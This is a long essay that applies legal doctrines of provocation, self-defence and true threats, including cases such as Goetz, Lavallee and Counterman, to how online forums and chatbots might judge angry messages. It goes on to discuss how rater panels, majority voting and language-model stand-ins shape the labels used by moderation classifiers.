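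### The American experiment with empathy

In the United States, many states kept a version of the old "heat of passion" rule. Others took up the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, murder becomes manslaughter if the killer acted under an extreme mental or emotional disturbance for which there is a "reasonable explanation or excuse". Jurors judge whether the explanation or excuse is reasonable from the viewpoint of a person in the killer's situation, under the circumstances as he believed them to be. The code requires no particular provoking act. *Extreme Emotional Disturbance* quotes Herbert Wechsler, one of the code's architects, as wanting jurors to show "whatever empathy" they could.

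The outcome then depends on what counts as part of a person's "situation", and courts have disagreed about that. In People v. Casassa (1980), a New York man had briefly dated a neighbour who told him she was not falling in love with him. He broke into the flat below hers to listen to her, and later broke into her flat and lay naked in her bed. When she refused a gift of drink from him, he killed her. The trial judge accepted that he had been extremely disturbed but found the disturbance so peculiar to him that it had no reasonable explanation. New York's highest court agreed, because the explanation for a disturbance had to be reasonable partly by other people's standards, even though the disturbance itself was a question about the defendant.

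Hawaii's Intermediate Court of Appeals went much further in State v. Dumlao (1986). Vidado Dumlao had shot his mother-in-law during a confrontation with his wife's brother, and testified that it was an accident. An expert witness diagnosed him with a paranoid personality disorder, with pathological jealousy and a readiness to counterattack at any slight. Dumlao had accused his wife of sleeping with her brothers. The court held that jurors should have had the option of convicting him of manslaughter, and that they could consider reasonableness from the viewpoint of a man with his disorder.

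Dumlao's suspicion made him dangerous to his family, and the court's decision allowed the same suspicion to make his reaction look more reasonable, though it did not require jurors to accept the plea. A chatbot that judged each user by "how things seem to someone like you" would have the same flaw, because it would treat a threat as more reasonable the more paranoid the user was.

### Whose anger counted as ordinary

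*Passion's Progress* (Nourse, 1997) systematically studied fifteen years of American passion-murder cases to see what such reforms had done. In a significant number of the cases from reform states, the victim had wanted to leave and there was no infidelity. Courts let juries consider manslaughter where a woman had moved her furniture out, planned a divorce or sought a protective order, and where a fiancée had danced with someone else. These findings show what juries were free to decide, not how often they sided with the killer. The pattern is still disturbing, because a protective order is a legal attempt to get away from a dangerous man, and his lawyers could offer it as the reason for his rage.

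English figures also show that the choice of standard can affect men and women unequally. The Law Commission's *Partial Defences to Murder Appendices* (2004) describes a study of provocation cases from 1997 to 2001, which may not include every case in which the defence was raised. In the copy on BAILII, a free database of legal documents, current or former partners had killed 15 of the 16 female victims but only 9 of the 47 male victims. So if jurors learn to see a partner's departure as grave provocation, women are harmed more than men.

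Cynthia Lee, an American legal scholar, argued in *Murder and the Reasonable Man* (2003) that this bias was built into the test. Judges and jurors saw anger as ordinary when a heterosexual man was defending his honour, typically after his wife had been unfaithful or another man had made a sexual advance. In Lee's view, jurors tend to treat what is typical as reasonable. She suggested that they imagine the parties' sex, race or sexual orientation swapped and ask whether the killing still seems understandable. She also wanted them to consider whether the act was reasonable, and not only the emotion. A service can make the swap in the text itself, by rewriting a message so that the landlord is furious with the tenant, and then check whether the system's decision changes.

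Rozelle (2005), in *Controlling Passion*, argues that most people who discover a partner's adultery manage to control themselves, so the law had been excusing a reaction that was never ordinary. Witmer-Rich (2018), in *The Heat of Passion and Blameworthy Reasons to Be Angry*, proposes asking whether the reasons for the anger are themselves blameworthy, and applies this test both to "panic" cases and to cases involving minority cultural or religious beliefs. A man may sincerely feel that another man's polite advance is a terrible insult, but if the feeling comes from contempt for gay people, it should not count in his favour. Judging the gravity of a provocation by the defendant's own characteristics needs this limit, because otherwise bigots would have the most grounds for claiming they were provoked.

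Some legislatures decided that the provocation defence could not be fixed. By 2010 three Australian jurisdictions had abolished it, according to Ramsey's *Provoking Change* (2010). In 2014 New South Wales kept a much narrower version, which requires the victim to have committed a serious crime against or affecting the killer and rules out a non-violent sexual advance. Abolition is easier where judges can vary the sentence for murder. England still has partial defences mainly to spare less culpable killers the mandatory life sentence, as the Law Commission's 2026 summary explains. A forum that can only ban people or ignore them has a similar problem and will be tempted to excuse too much. If it can also hide a sentence in a post, send a warning or impose a short pause, it can take the landlord's mockery into account without treating a threat as harmless.

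### Why hold self-control constant

The best-known argument for a uniform standard is equal treatment. In R v Lesbini (1914), Mr Justice Avory objected that if jurors adjusted the test to each man's temper, a bad-tempered man would be convicted of manslaughter where a good-tempered one would be guilty of murder. People who never tried to control their anger would have an excuse unavailable to those who worked at it.

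Lord Hoffmann tried to prevent this in Smith by telling jurors not to let a man rely on his violent disposition, but the instruction works only if jurors can tell a violent disposition from an illness.

The other argument is that the target of the anger, here the landlord, is entitled to the same safety whether his tenant is placid or explosive. A standard that drops to match each person's temper gives the least protection to people who live with someone explosive, and they need more protection than most. Gardner and Macklem add that people usually want others to see their anger as a response to something that happened, and that it can be demeaning to hear that they could not help it. The tenant may feel demeaned if she tells a chatbot that her landlord robbed her and it treats her as unwell.

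The service can still take her circumstances into account. It can ask how serious the loss and the mockery were for her, but apply the same standard of self-control to everyone, by asking how an adult of ordinary restraint might respond to a wrong that serious. If the deposit was to pay for her next flat, the wrong was graver. If she had been drinking, she may have found restraint harder, but that doesn't make what the landlord did any worse. The Holley majority treated intoxication this way.

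Critics complained that the split demanded "mental gymnastics" of jurors, who had to remember a characteristic for one question and forget it for the other. The Holley majority thought the critics were exaggerating. A service can reduce the difficulty by putting the questions to raters separately, though a rater who has just read about a user's depression may find it hard to ignore. Users who are ill also need another route, as defendants have in diminished responsibility. This could be an offer of support or a reviewer who can reduce the penalty.

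The comparison should also cover what the person did when angry. Uriah Woods, whose case reached the Privy Council from Trinidad and Tobago, struck his former partner 22 times with a cutlass. His lawyers argued that jurors should ask only whether an ordinary person might have killed at all. The Privy Council reviewed the English cases and found no support in them for ignoring what the defendant actually did. A moderator should likewise consider what the cheated tenant posted as well as whether her fury was understandable, because many tenants would be as angry as she was but far fewer would post the landlord's address under "I could kill him".

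### Four people to compare the tenant with

Comparing the tenant with any ordinary user takes the least data. The forum needs only her message and a view on how adults there may speak to and about each other. She cannot gain leniency by inventing a cruel landlord, although someone with worse intentions could pass by making threats in calm, polite prose. The main fault, as in Bedder, is that the comparison ignores her circumstances, because the ordinary user has not just lost a deposit. The imagined user also tends to talk like whoever labelled the examples, so people who talk differently look extreme.

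An ordinary user in her situation is a fairer comparison but needs more evidence, such as the landlord's letter, the contract and ideally his side of the story. The dispute service has much of this, but the forum has only her word, and she could crop a screenshot, or goad the landlord and post only his reply. The forum can reasonably believe her when the only result is a gentler warning, and ask for more evidence before leaving up something that might endanger him. Stereotypes can affect the estimate of how grave the provocation was, for instance if a moderator who has never been short of money assumes that a deposit is trivial. Unless the service limits what "situation" means, its standard will drift towards the one in Dumlao. A usable test from the English statute is to leave out any fact that matters only because it makes her less restrained.

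To compare her with a typical member of her group, a service has to know or guess her age, sex, ethnicity or religion, and have evidence of how that group behaves. Much of this information is sensitive, users can lie about it, and members of any group differ in temper. If the service believes that women are mild, it will punish the tenant for ordinary anger. If it believes that people from her background are fiery, it will excuse more threats from them, and their partners and neighbours, who often share that background, will be threatened more. Age is the strongest exception, because self-control develops as children grow up, and a service should expect less of a 13-year-old. The Holley majority doubted that self-control varies by sex. Knowing about a group helps more in understanding what words mean and how much a slur hurts than in deciding how much restraint its members owe.

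Comparing the tenant with her own usual self requires months of messages, which a forum may not have and a chatbot company perhaps should not keep. This comparison is also the easiest to manipulate. Someone who threatens people every day soon has a record that makes the next threat look normal, while the tenant, who has never written anything like this, gets flagged. A record can also lead reviewers to dismiss a habitually angry woman on the one night she is in danger. A sudden change in a user's tone is a fair reason to ask whether they are all right, but it should not decide whether they have broken a rule.

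For a penalty, the best person to compare the tenant with is an ordinary adult who has lost the same deposit and read the same letter. That person might well write in capitals at two in the morning, and might say "I could kill him" to a friend. If she posted that sentence on a public forum where the landlord could read it, she would probably delete it if a moderator asked her to, and the tenant should have the same chance. This assumes that the letter was mocking. If the landlord meant it as a clumsy joke, or the tenant read contempt into a form letter, the service also has to decide whether to judge her by the situation she was in or the one she believed she was in.

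## Deciding how far the person's own perception counts

Suppose the landlord sent a template letter and meant no mockery, but the tenant, reading it late at night, took a stock phrase for contempt. She is then furious about an insult that did not happen. Courts have long dealt with such mistakes in self-defence cases, because frightened people often strike someone who was no danger to them. In these cases, courts consider whether the fear was reasonable, rather than the provocation question of how much feeling the law can tolerate.

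A man walking home at night might feel a hand on his shoulder, take the stranger behind him for a robber and punch him, when the stranger was only returning a dropped wallet. Under one of the two main rules, which many American states follow, the man has a defence only if he reasonably believed that he was in danger and had to use force. If he was honestly terrified but had no good reason to be, the defence fails.

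In English law, jurors assess a claim of self-defence on the facts as the defendant genuinely believed them to be. *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person* explains that whether his belief was reasonable matters only as evidence of whether he really held it, since jurors will doubt a man who says he feared something absurd. His force must still be reasonable on the facts he believed. If he honestly mistook a stranger for a robber, one punch may be reasonable, but he can still be guilty if he kicked the stranger unconscious, because that would be an unreasonable response even to a real robbery.

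The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, takes a middle course. An honest belief is a defence to murder, but someone who formed it recklessly or negligently can be guilty of a lesser homicide.

Under the American rule, a moderator would make no allowance for the mockery the tenant saw in the letter unless an ordinary reader might also have seen it. Under the English rule, the moderator would judge her as if her landlord had mocked her. The English rule is kinder, but it depends on finding out what she believed. Lawyers can cross-examine a defendant about that, but a moderator has only what she wrote, and anyone can claim to have felt insulted. The code's graded approach suits a forum better, because a moderator can give an honest but careless reader a lighter penalty without excusing her completely.

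### What jurors may know about the frightened person

A rule that a belief must be reasonable can be strict or lenient, depending on how much jurors hear about the person who was afraid. On 22 December 1984 Bernhard Goetz shot four young Black men on a New York subway train after one of them said "give me five dollars". None of them showed a weapon, and Goetz told the police he was certain that none had a gun. But he had been injured in a mugging in 1981, and he said he feared being "maimed". By his own account, he then went back to one who seemed unhurt, said "here's another", and fired a shot that severed the young man's spinal cord.

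A member of the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, asked what "reasonably believes" meant. The prosecutor told the jurors to consider whether Goetz had acted as a reasonable man would in his situation. Two lower courts thought this was a mistake because Goetz's beliefs only had to be reasonable to him, and they dismissed most of the charges. New York's highest court reinstated them. Chief Judge Wachtler (1986), in *People v Goetz*, wrote that the lower courts' reading would let citizens "set their own standards for the permissible use of force", and even let a person with delusions kill without punishment.

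Unlike the judges in Bedder, Wachtler let jurors consider the defendant's history when applying the reasonable-man standard. They could consider what Goetz knew about the four men, the physical attributes of everyone involved, and any past experience that gave him a reasonable basis for expecting a robbery. The 1981 mugging could therefore count in his favour, but only as a reason for his fear, and jurors were free to find it a poor one. The phrase "physical attributes" is risky because it covers skin colour as well as size. Size affects how dangerous a man is in a fight, but the opinion does not rule out considering skin colour too.

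Yvonne Wanrow's physical disadvantage was central to her case. In August 1972 she was spending the night at a friend's house in Spokane, Washington, with eight children in the house. The friend's daughter had identified a neighbour, William Wesler, as the man who had molested her, and the police had said they could not arrest him until Monday. At about five in the morning Wesler came in drunk and refused to leave. He was 6 feet 2 inches tall, while Wanrow was 5 feet 4 and on a crutch with a broken leg. She testified that she turned round, found him right behind her and shot him by reflex.

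In *State v. Wanrow* (1977), the Washington Supreme Court reversed Wanrow's conviction for murdering Wesler. The trial judge had told jurors to weigh the danger by what happened "at or immediately before the killing", which left out nearly everything that made Wesler frightening. Justice Utter held that jurors should consider everything Wanrow knew, however long she had known it, and that they had to consider her own perceptions, including those that came from the country's history of sex discrimination. He also objected that the judge's persistent "he" and "his" suggested a fight between two men, when few women had been taught to fight off a man without using a weapon.

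Only four of the eight judges joined this part of the opinion. It is also inconsistent, judging Wanrow in one place by "her own subjective impressions" and in another by what reasonably cautious people would honestly have believed. The court also let stand the trial judge's refusal to hear an expert on how Wanrow's Native American culture affected her perceptions. Coker and Harrison point out in *The Story of Wanrow* that law textbooks present the case as being about fair trials for women, although race and racism also mattered.

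Angélique Lavallee's case tested whether a fear can be reasonable when no attack is under way. In August 1986 she shot her partner, Kevin Rust, in the back of the head as he walked out of a room. He had beaten her for years, and she told the arresting officer that Rust had threatened to kill her once their guests left. A jury acquitted her after hearing a psychiatrist testify, an appeal court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored the acquittal (Morris and Pilon, *The Battered Wife Defence*, 1990).

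Earlier judges had required the danger to be imminent. Justice Bertha Wilson thought this usually made sense, because someone who strikes back long after an assault may want revenge. But a woman who has lived with a violent man may be able to tell an attack is coming when an outsider could not. Wilson wrote that making her wait for the first blow would be like sentencing her to "murder by installment". She compared Lavallee to a hostage whose captor says he will kill her in three days, and who kills him on the first day when she gets the chance. Jurors needed an expert because they would otherwise ask why Lavallee had not left, and take her staying as a sign that the beatings were not so bad.

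Wilson did not excuse every killing by an abused woman, noting that abused women may also kill for reasons other than self-defence. In *Regina v. Malott* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada still required a mistake about an assault to be reasonable as well as honest. Morris and Pilon also report the worry that if experts present "battered wife syndrome" as a disorder, the woman's fear will seem abnormal instead of her partner's violence, and a woman who does not fit the expected pattern may lose the defence.

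In each of these cases, the person's past mattered mainly as evidence of the danger. Provocation law makes a similar distinction when it counts a person's history towards the gravity of an insult but not towards the restraint expected of them. Lavallee's past was stronger evidence than Goetz's. She had learned over several years what Rust did when he was angry, while Goetz could infer very little about four strangers on a train from having been mugged in 1981.

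### The reasonable racist

The American legal scholar Jody Armour made the hardest objection to relying on ordinary fear in *Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism* (1997). He imagines a woman using a cash machine late on a rainy night in a mostly white, wealthy neighbourhood. A young Black man in a trench coat walks in to use the machine and reaches inside his coat. She points a pistol at him. He throws out the hand holding his wallet and shouts at her not to shoot, but she kills him.

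She might first argue that most people would have been afraid of him. Armour cites polls in which most Americans thought Black people "prone to violence", so this could well have been true in 1990s America. But if a fear is reasonable whenever most people would feel it, a prejudice becomes a better defence the more people share it, and an innocent man has less right not to be shot the worse his neighbours think of him. Any standard that equates reasonable with common has this result, even if it measures what is common accurately.

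Her second argument would be that Black people commit a disproportionate share of violent crimes, so she was only following the statistics. If, to use invented figures, 3 in every 100,000 men from one group who approach a cash machine intend to rob someone, against 1 in 100,000 from another, a man from the first group is three times as likely to be a robber. Yet 99,997 of every 100,000 men in that group only want to use the machine. Armour adds that how sure a person needs to be depends on the situation. With the same information, someone may be entitled to say "I know my dog is leashed" in one setting but be criminally wrong to say it in another.

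If a Black attacker had assaulted her before, she could also argue that the trauma made her fear understandable. Armour mentions a decision holding that such an assault could produce a fear of all Black people severe enough to justify disability benefits. The fear is much easier to accept there, because the benefits help the frightened person without harming the people she fears. Accepting the fear as grounds for self-defence would excuse her for killing one of them.

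Goetz's trial shows how such arguments can work without anyone stating them. According to Armour, Goetz's lawyer called the four men "savages" and "predators on society", and a predominantly white jury acquitted Goetz of the shootings. The same prejudice may make a Black defendant's fear look exaggerated. Karmelo Anthony, a Black teenager, said he had fatally stabbed a white teenager in self-defence. After Anthony's conviction, Randall (2026) asked in *When Reasonableness Is White* who gets to decide which fear is reasonable.

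Garvey, in *Self-Defense and the Mistaken Racist*, argues against convicting a killer who honestly believes that a Black man is about to kill him but would not have believed it of a white man. He argues that a conviction would punish the killer for his beliefs, when a liberal state should punish only the choice to cause harm that the law forbids. *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person* argues that two readings of the reasonableness standard are unfair, one because it blames people for biases they may not be at fault for having, and the other because it builds racist stereotypes into the law.

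A criminal court can't fully avoid this problem, because it has to convict or acquit the person who was afraid. An online service usually has more options, and refusing to act on someone's fear is much less serious than imprisoning them for it. If someone on a neighbourhood app reports a Black man as "suspicious" and it turns out he only walked past, the app can decline to alert the neighbours without punishing the person who reported him.

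### The reasonable woman

A standard based on common reactions can also be too insensitive. Kerry Ellison worked for the US tax service in California, where a colleague she barely knew, Sterling Gray, handed her a note saying he had cried over her. She asked another colleague to tell him to leave her alone. Gray then sent her a three-page letter that mentioned sex several times and described "watching" her. She was frightened and asked for one of them to be transferred. When she sued for sexual harassment, a trial court called his conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial".

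A federal appeals court disagreed. In *Ellison v. Brady*, Judge Beezer (1991) held that courts should ask whether a reasonable woman would find the conduct severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive workplace. If they asked only whether a reasonable person might behave as Gray did, harassers could carry on because harassment was common. Women are also far more often victims of sexual assault, so they have reason to wonder whether a strange letter is the start of something worse, while many men might see only a clumsy romantic. Gray's intentions did not decide the case, because the law addressed the effect on the workplace.

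Beezer's test partly avoids Armour's problem because it doesn't depend on the most common male view, and it still excludes the "rare hyper-sensitive employee". But it replaces one typical person with another. Beezer acknowledged that women's views vary widely, and a woman who laughed at such letters, or was frightened by milder ones, might be told she was not a reasonable woman. Judge Stephens, dissenting, objected that Beezer's test rested on the assumption that men lacked the same sensibilities, and that the majority had taken no evidence on the point. He preferred a neutral word such as "victim" or "target". Haag (1993), in *The Reasonable Woman Standard*, goes further and argues that the test perpetuates sex discrimination at work.

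Most of what made Ellison's fear reasonable can be stated without a theory of how women feel. A near-stranger had watched her, written to her about sex and kept writing after she asked him to stop, and she knew how often women are assaulted. A rater can be told to imagine receiving that letter with that knowledge. This keeps Beezer's main insight that the recipient may have good reasons for their reaction that the sender has never needed to think about. It also works when the frightened person is a man.

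### Words that frighten others

Ellison's employer could be liable even if Gray meant no harm, but imprisoning someone is a different matter. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician in Colorado who never replied. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. One message told her to die. She became afraid to walk alone and cancelled performances. The state prosecuted him under a stalking law that covers repeated messages that cause serious emotional distress and would cause it in a reasonable person (Rosen, 2024, *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law*). A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

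Counterman argued that his messages were protected speech. The US Constitution does not protect "true threats", which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence rather than jokes or exaggeration. The Colorado courts applied a reasonable-listener test. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the state had to show that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, but did not have to show that Counterman meant them as threats.

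In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two, as Howe (2023) reported in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*. A statement is still a threat because of what it conveys to the person receiving it, but prosecutors must now also prove that the speaker was at least reckless. *Counterman v. Colorado*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU, quotes the requirement that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his words as threatening violence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone or was certain that he would.

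The majority feared that people would otherwise keep quiet about legitimate matters in case a jury misread them. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought a purely objective test was safe enough if the imagined listener knew the full context. Critics also complained that a man who had pestered a stranger for two years was a stalker and did not need a rule designed to protect a single misunderstood remark.

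The two parts of the test can give different results for the tenant. Suppose she posts "I could kill him" as a bitter joke in a renters' group where people say it about every landlord, and someone forwards a screenshot to her landlord. A reasonable person in his place, seeing only the screenshot, might take it as a threat. If it never occurred to her that anyone would, she was at most careless, which under Counterman is not enough to convict her of making a true threat. The result can be the same if she writes the words in a private notebook and her landlord later finds it. He may be terrified, but she did not disregard a risk she had no idea existed.

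Much depends on how much context the imagined reader has. In Watts v. United States (1969), a young man at a protest against the Vietnam War said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The crowd laughed, and the court held that his statement was not a true threat. Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag (2023), in *Assessing Online True Threats and Their Impacts*, point out that online posts easily lose this kind of context when people share them elsewhere. They suggest asking whether a message was public, in a closed group or sent directly, and whether the people involved knew each other. They also warn that prejudice may lead the reasonable listener to find a threat in rap lyrics, for example, but not in a burning cross.

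A company's rule does not have to follow Counterman, because the First Amendment restricts governments, and hiding a post is a much milder penalty than prison. A private forum can reasonably hide "I could kill him" because the landlord would find it frightening, whatever the tenant meant, and suspend only people who knew how their words would sound. A warning helps to identify those people. If a moderator tells the tenant that the sentence reads as a threat and she posts it again, she can no longer say that this never occurred to her.

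### Whose perception a service should use

When a user says they are afraid, a chatbot should accept an honest fear as grounds for helping. If a woman thinks her former partner is outside, it can tell her how to reach the police without first deciding whether he is there. Helping doesn't require the chatbot to agree with everything a user believes. If a man says his neighbours are pumping gas through the walls, it can take his distress seriously without confirming that they are.

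Before the service acts against the person the user fears, it needs reasons that would persuade someone other than the user. Those reasons should concern what that person has done, not what people who look like him are supposed to do. A history of violence between the two counts for a great deal, even if it makes the user's words sound worse. A friend had twice seen Lavallee point a gun at Rust and threaten to kill him if he touched her again. Typed into a chatbot, "I'll kill him if he touches me again" would look like a conditional threat, but it would also be a sign that someone was beating her. Both readings would have been right, because Lavallee was in danger and did kill Rust. A system that picked only one reading would have missed the danger to one of them.

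When a user's words may frighten someone, the AI should imagine how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would read them, knowing what the recipient knows. For the tenant's forum post, the recipient is the landlord, who may remember a friendly tenancy or an earlier scene on his doorstep. How the tenant understood her words should affect the penalty, but it doesn't make the post less alarming to him.

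If she types the sentence to a chatbot and nobody else reads it, the service has no frightened recipient whose view it could adopt. Counterman's question is also a poor fit, because she has little reason to think about how the landlord would take words he will never see. The only fear left to judge is the operator's own, that she will do what she says. If its staff report her to the police, they are indirectly using force against her because of a belief about danger. That puts them in much the same position as the man who felt a hand on his shoulder, so their belief should have to be reasonable as well as honest. It isn't enough that most reviewers would find her message alarming, since most people may also have been afraid of the man in the trench coat.

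## Collecting judgments from people and from language models

If it is not enough that most reviewers find the tenant's message alarming, the service needs a better way to represent a reasonable person's judgment in data. In practice, whoever supplies a classifier's labels sets its standard of what is reasonable. The forum could ask renters, hire raters, or have a language model answer in their place. The wording of the question also matters, because the same rater may answer "Would you have posted this?" and "Should anyone post this?" differently.

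### Between the average and the ideal

Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether reasonable behaviour is what people usually do or what they ought to do. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how ordinary people use the word. In the main experiment, 217 people recruited online answered 13 questions about quantities that matter in law, such as how long a defendant waits for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average amount, a second gave the ideal amount, a third gave the reasonable amount, and a fourth read how jurors use the idea of reasonableness and then gave the legally reasonable amount. For the wait before trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, seven for the ideal and ten for the legally reasonable amount. The legally reasonable answer fell between the average and the ideal on 11 of the 13 questions. Two smaller experiments on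 everyday quantities, such as hours of television, showed the same pattern on 17 of 20 questions in one and 18 of 20 in the other.

The labels a forum averages depend on whether raters judge what is ideal, usual or reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters think a cheated renter's post should ideally score 2 out of 10 for heat, that such posts usually score 6, and that anything up to 4 is reasonable. If the forum asks only whether a post is "appropriate", raters may answer with their ideal, and the classifier will then flag posts at 3 and 4 that the same raters would have called reasonable. If the classifier learns instead from what renters usually post, it will accept almost anything common.

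Adding more raters does not solve this. Tobia considered whether a reasonable amount might be the average of different people's ideals. If it were, the reasonable answers should have fallen above and below the ideal about equally often, but 12 of the 13 legally reasonable answers fell on the same side of the ideal as the average amount. A forum that averages a thousand raters' ideals therefore gets a precise estimate of the ideal, which is still stricter than what those raters would call reasonable.

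Participants in these experiments did not judge emotions, so it is only a plausible guess that anger works the same way. The pattern seems to hold outside the United States. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) put 33 such questions to 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of the countries, the reasonable answer lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on at least 85% of the questions. In India, it did so on 30%. Tobia's later essay, *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026), concludes that the evidence counts against two rival ideas: that people judge reasonableness by weighing costs and benefits, and that they judge it by a demanding moral test.

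The amounts themselves varied a good deal. The typical German answer was that a landlord should give 48 hours' notice before entering a flat, while the typical American answer was 24. Tobia and colleagues warn that they recruited people differently in each country, so these figures are poor evidence about national attitudes. Still, a forum with users in both countries has reason not to take its numbers from just one country.

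Raters should not know what happened after a user sent a message. Tobia and colleagues describe an older experiment in which mock jurors judged therapists who had assessed whether a patient was dangerous. When the jurors read that the patient later became violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when they read that no violence followed and 9% when they read nothing about the outcome. A company that builds its training examples from notorious cases, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting, will get stricter labels if its raters recognise the case.

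Raters also imagine their own reference person if nobody describes one. In *How to make a reasonable person*, participants started with the defendant and kept the attributes they considered normal. A rater who has always owned a home may therefore not imagine someone who needs the deposit back from their last flat to pay for the next one. If raters are supposed to consider that fact, the instructions have to include it.

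### What a majority vote hides

Usually, several raters label each message, the label with the most votes becomes the correct answer, and the classifier learns to predict it. If three of five raters call the tenant's post a threat and two call it venting, the post goes into the training data as a threat, as if all five had agreed.

This process usually removes minority views. Suppose one potential rater in five would recognise the tenant's way of talking as harmless. In a randomly chosen panel of five, these raters will form a majority only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, the training data will not record their view.

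Keeping every individual label does not fully remove the problem, because ordinary training still rewards a model for predicting the largest group's opinion, as Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning*. They also show how much majority voting can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. A common measure is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On this measure, one toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels but only 0.73 once researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the 0.95 mainly reflected its agreement with the majority.

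*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found 48 that settle disagreements among raters by simple majority and 27 that bring in extra raters. Nine discard the disputed items, which removes the borderline messages that a moderator most needs help with. More than half of the datasets surveyed give no information about who the raters were.

The survey also distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which are meant to make all raters apply the same interpretation, from descriptive instructions, which are meant to record how people differ. A single correct label makes sense for a prescriptive rule such as "remove any post that gives a private person's home address". It makes much less sense for whether "I could kill him" sounds like a threat, since the forum is asking because readers may differ.

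### How ratings vary with the rater

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that conservative raters, and raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to mark anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to mark African American English as toxic. A year later, Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbots' replies. Most datasets have a handful of raters per item, but in DICES 123 people judged each of 350 conversations, and about 73 judged each conversation in another set of 990.

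Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed both sets of DICES ratings, Sap's data and a large toxicity dataset from 2021. They calculated a polarisation score for each comment from the number of raters who gave each rating. The score is near 0 when the ratings cluster around one value and 1 when they form two separate peaks of equal height. In a simulated example, a misogynistic comment scored 0.62 when all the ratings were counted together, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so most of the split was between the sexes.

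In the real data, the rater's race was linked to polarisation in three of the four datasets, and gender in at least two. Differences were often larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious raters. The paper's formula and its explanation are inconsistent about what a negative score for a group means, so the results are more reliable on whether a trait is linked to polarisation than on which way a group leans.

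Comparing averages can miss such splits. Suppose only women find one post threatening and only men find another threatening. Men and women then have the same average across the two posts, although they disagree about both. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos advise against pooling ratings across comments for this reason.

In the two datasets with few raters per comment, some comments stayed polarised however the researchers grouped the raters. The researchers suspect that the panels lacked people with a relevant trait. They also found that about 20 raters per comment are enough for a fairly reliable estimate and that adding more helps little, though this rests mostly on DICES, since hardly any other dataset has so many. Researchers often have far fewer. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which tries to predict ratings from raters' backgrounds, uses data with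 an average of about four raters per text for hate speech and six for toxicity.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from people inside and outside the groups that comments targeted, and which side was stricter depended on the group. Outsiders rated comments about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, so they seem to have missed some harm. But they rated comments about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A moderation system that learned from those outsiders could remove posts that the people it was meant to protect considered harmless.

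Even recent, careful studies can use a narrow pool of raters. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language in six languages, used 17 raters, all of them university staff or students. Eight were taking a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence, including all three who rated the Turkish texts. Three students on one degree course are a small sample from which to judge how Turkish speakers argue. Researchers who want a wider range of raters can use some of the datasets listed in *Beyond Consensus* (2026). For one of these, CREHate, people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States rated English hate speech.

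### Choosing a panel on purpose

Jury learning, a method that Gordon and colleagues propose, requires someone to choose openly whose votes count. It starts from a dataset that records who gave each label. A moderator then chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American or Pacific Islander jurors.

The system picks raters from the dataset who fit those descriptions and predicts how each would label the new comment, much as a film service predicts how a customer would rate a film they have not seen. It repeats the draw many times with different jurors, averages the votes of each jury, and reports the median of those averages. The moderator sees a result such as "58% of this jury would call the comment toxic" and can look up who dissented. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up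 that would reverse the decision.

Eighteen moderators of online communities tried the method. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool behind a large toxicity dataset, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. Their average error in representing individual jurors was 0.62 points on the rating scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

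If that rate held on a forum that classifies a million posts a year, the choice of jury would determine the outcome for 140,000 of them. The experiment shows that when ordinary moderators have to choose whose opinions count, they choose different people from those whose opinions count by default. It does not show that the new decisions were better, because there was no independent answer to check them against.

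This method predicts jurors' votes from how they labelled other messages, without having them read the tenant's post. The predictions are likely to be worst for groups with few raters in the data. A moderator can also choose jurors who will give the result they want, though others can see the jury's composition. The data may also leave out relevant traits. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, datasets that describe their raters most often give age, gender and language. For the tenant's post, it may matter more whether a rater has ever lost a deposit or received a threat, and the forum would probably have to ask raters about that itself.

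### Language models as stand-ins

Panels of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) prompts a model with a rater's demographic details and has it score a comment from 1 to 5 from that person's perspective, with a short explanation. The prompt's sample answer gives a 5 because the comment is aggressive and targets the imaginary rater's own demographic. This example may teach the model to answer the way people expect a member of the group to answer. Those expectations could be wrong, since Black raters in *ModelCitizens* often judged comments targeting Black people less severely than raters outside the group did.

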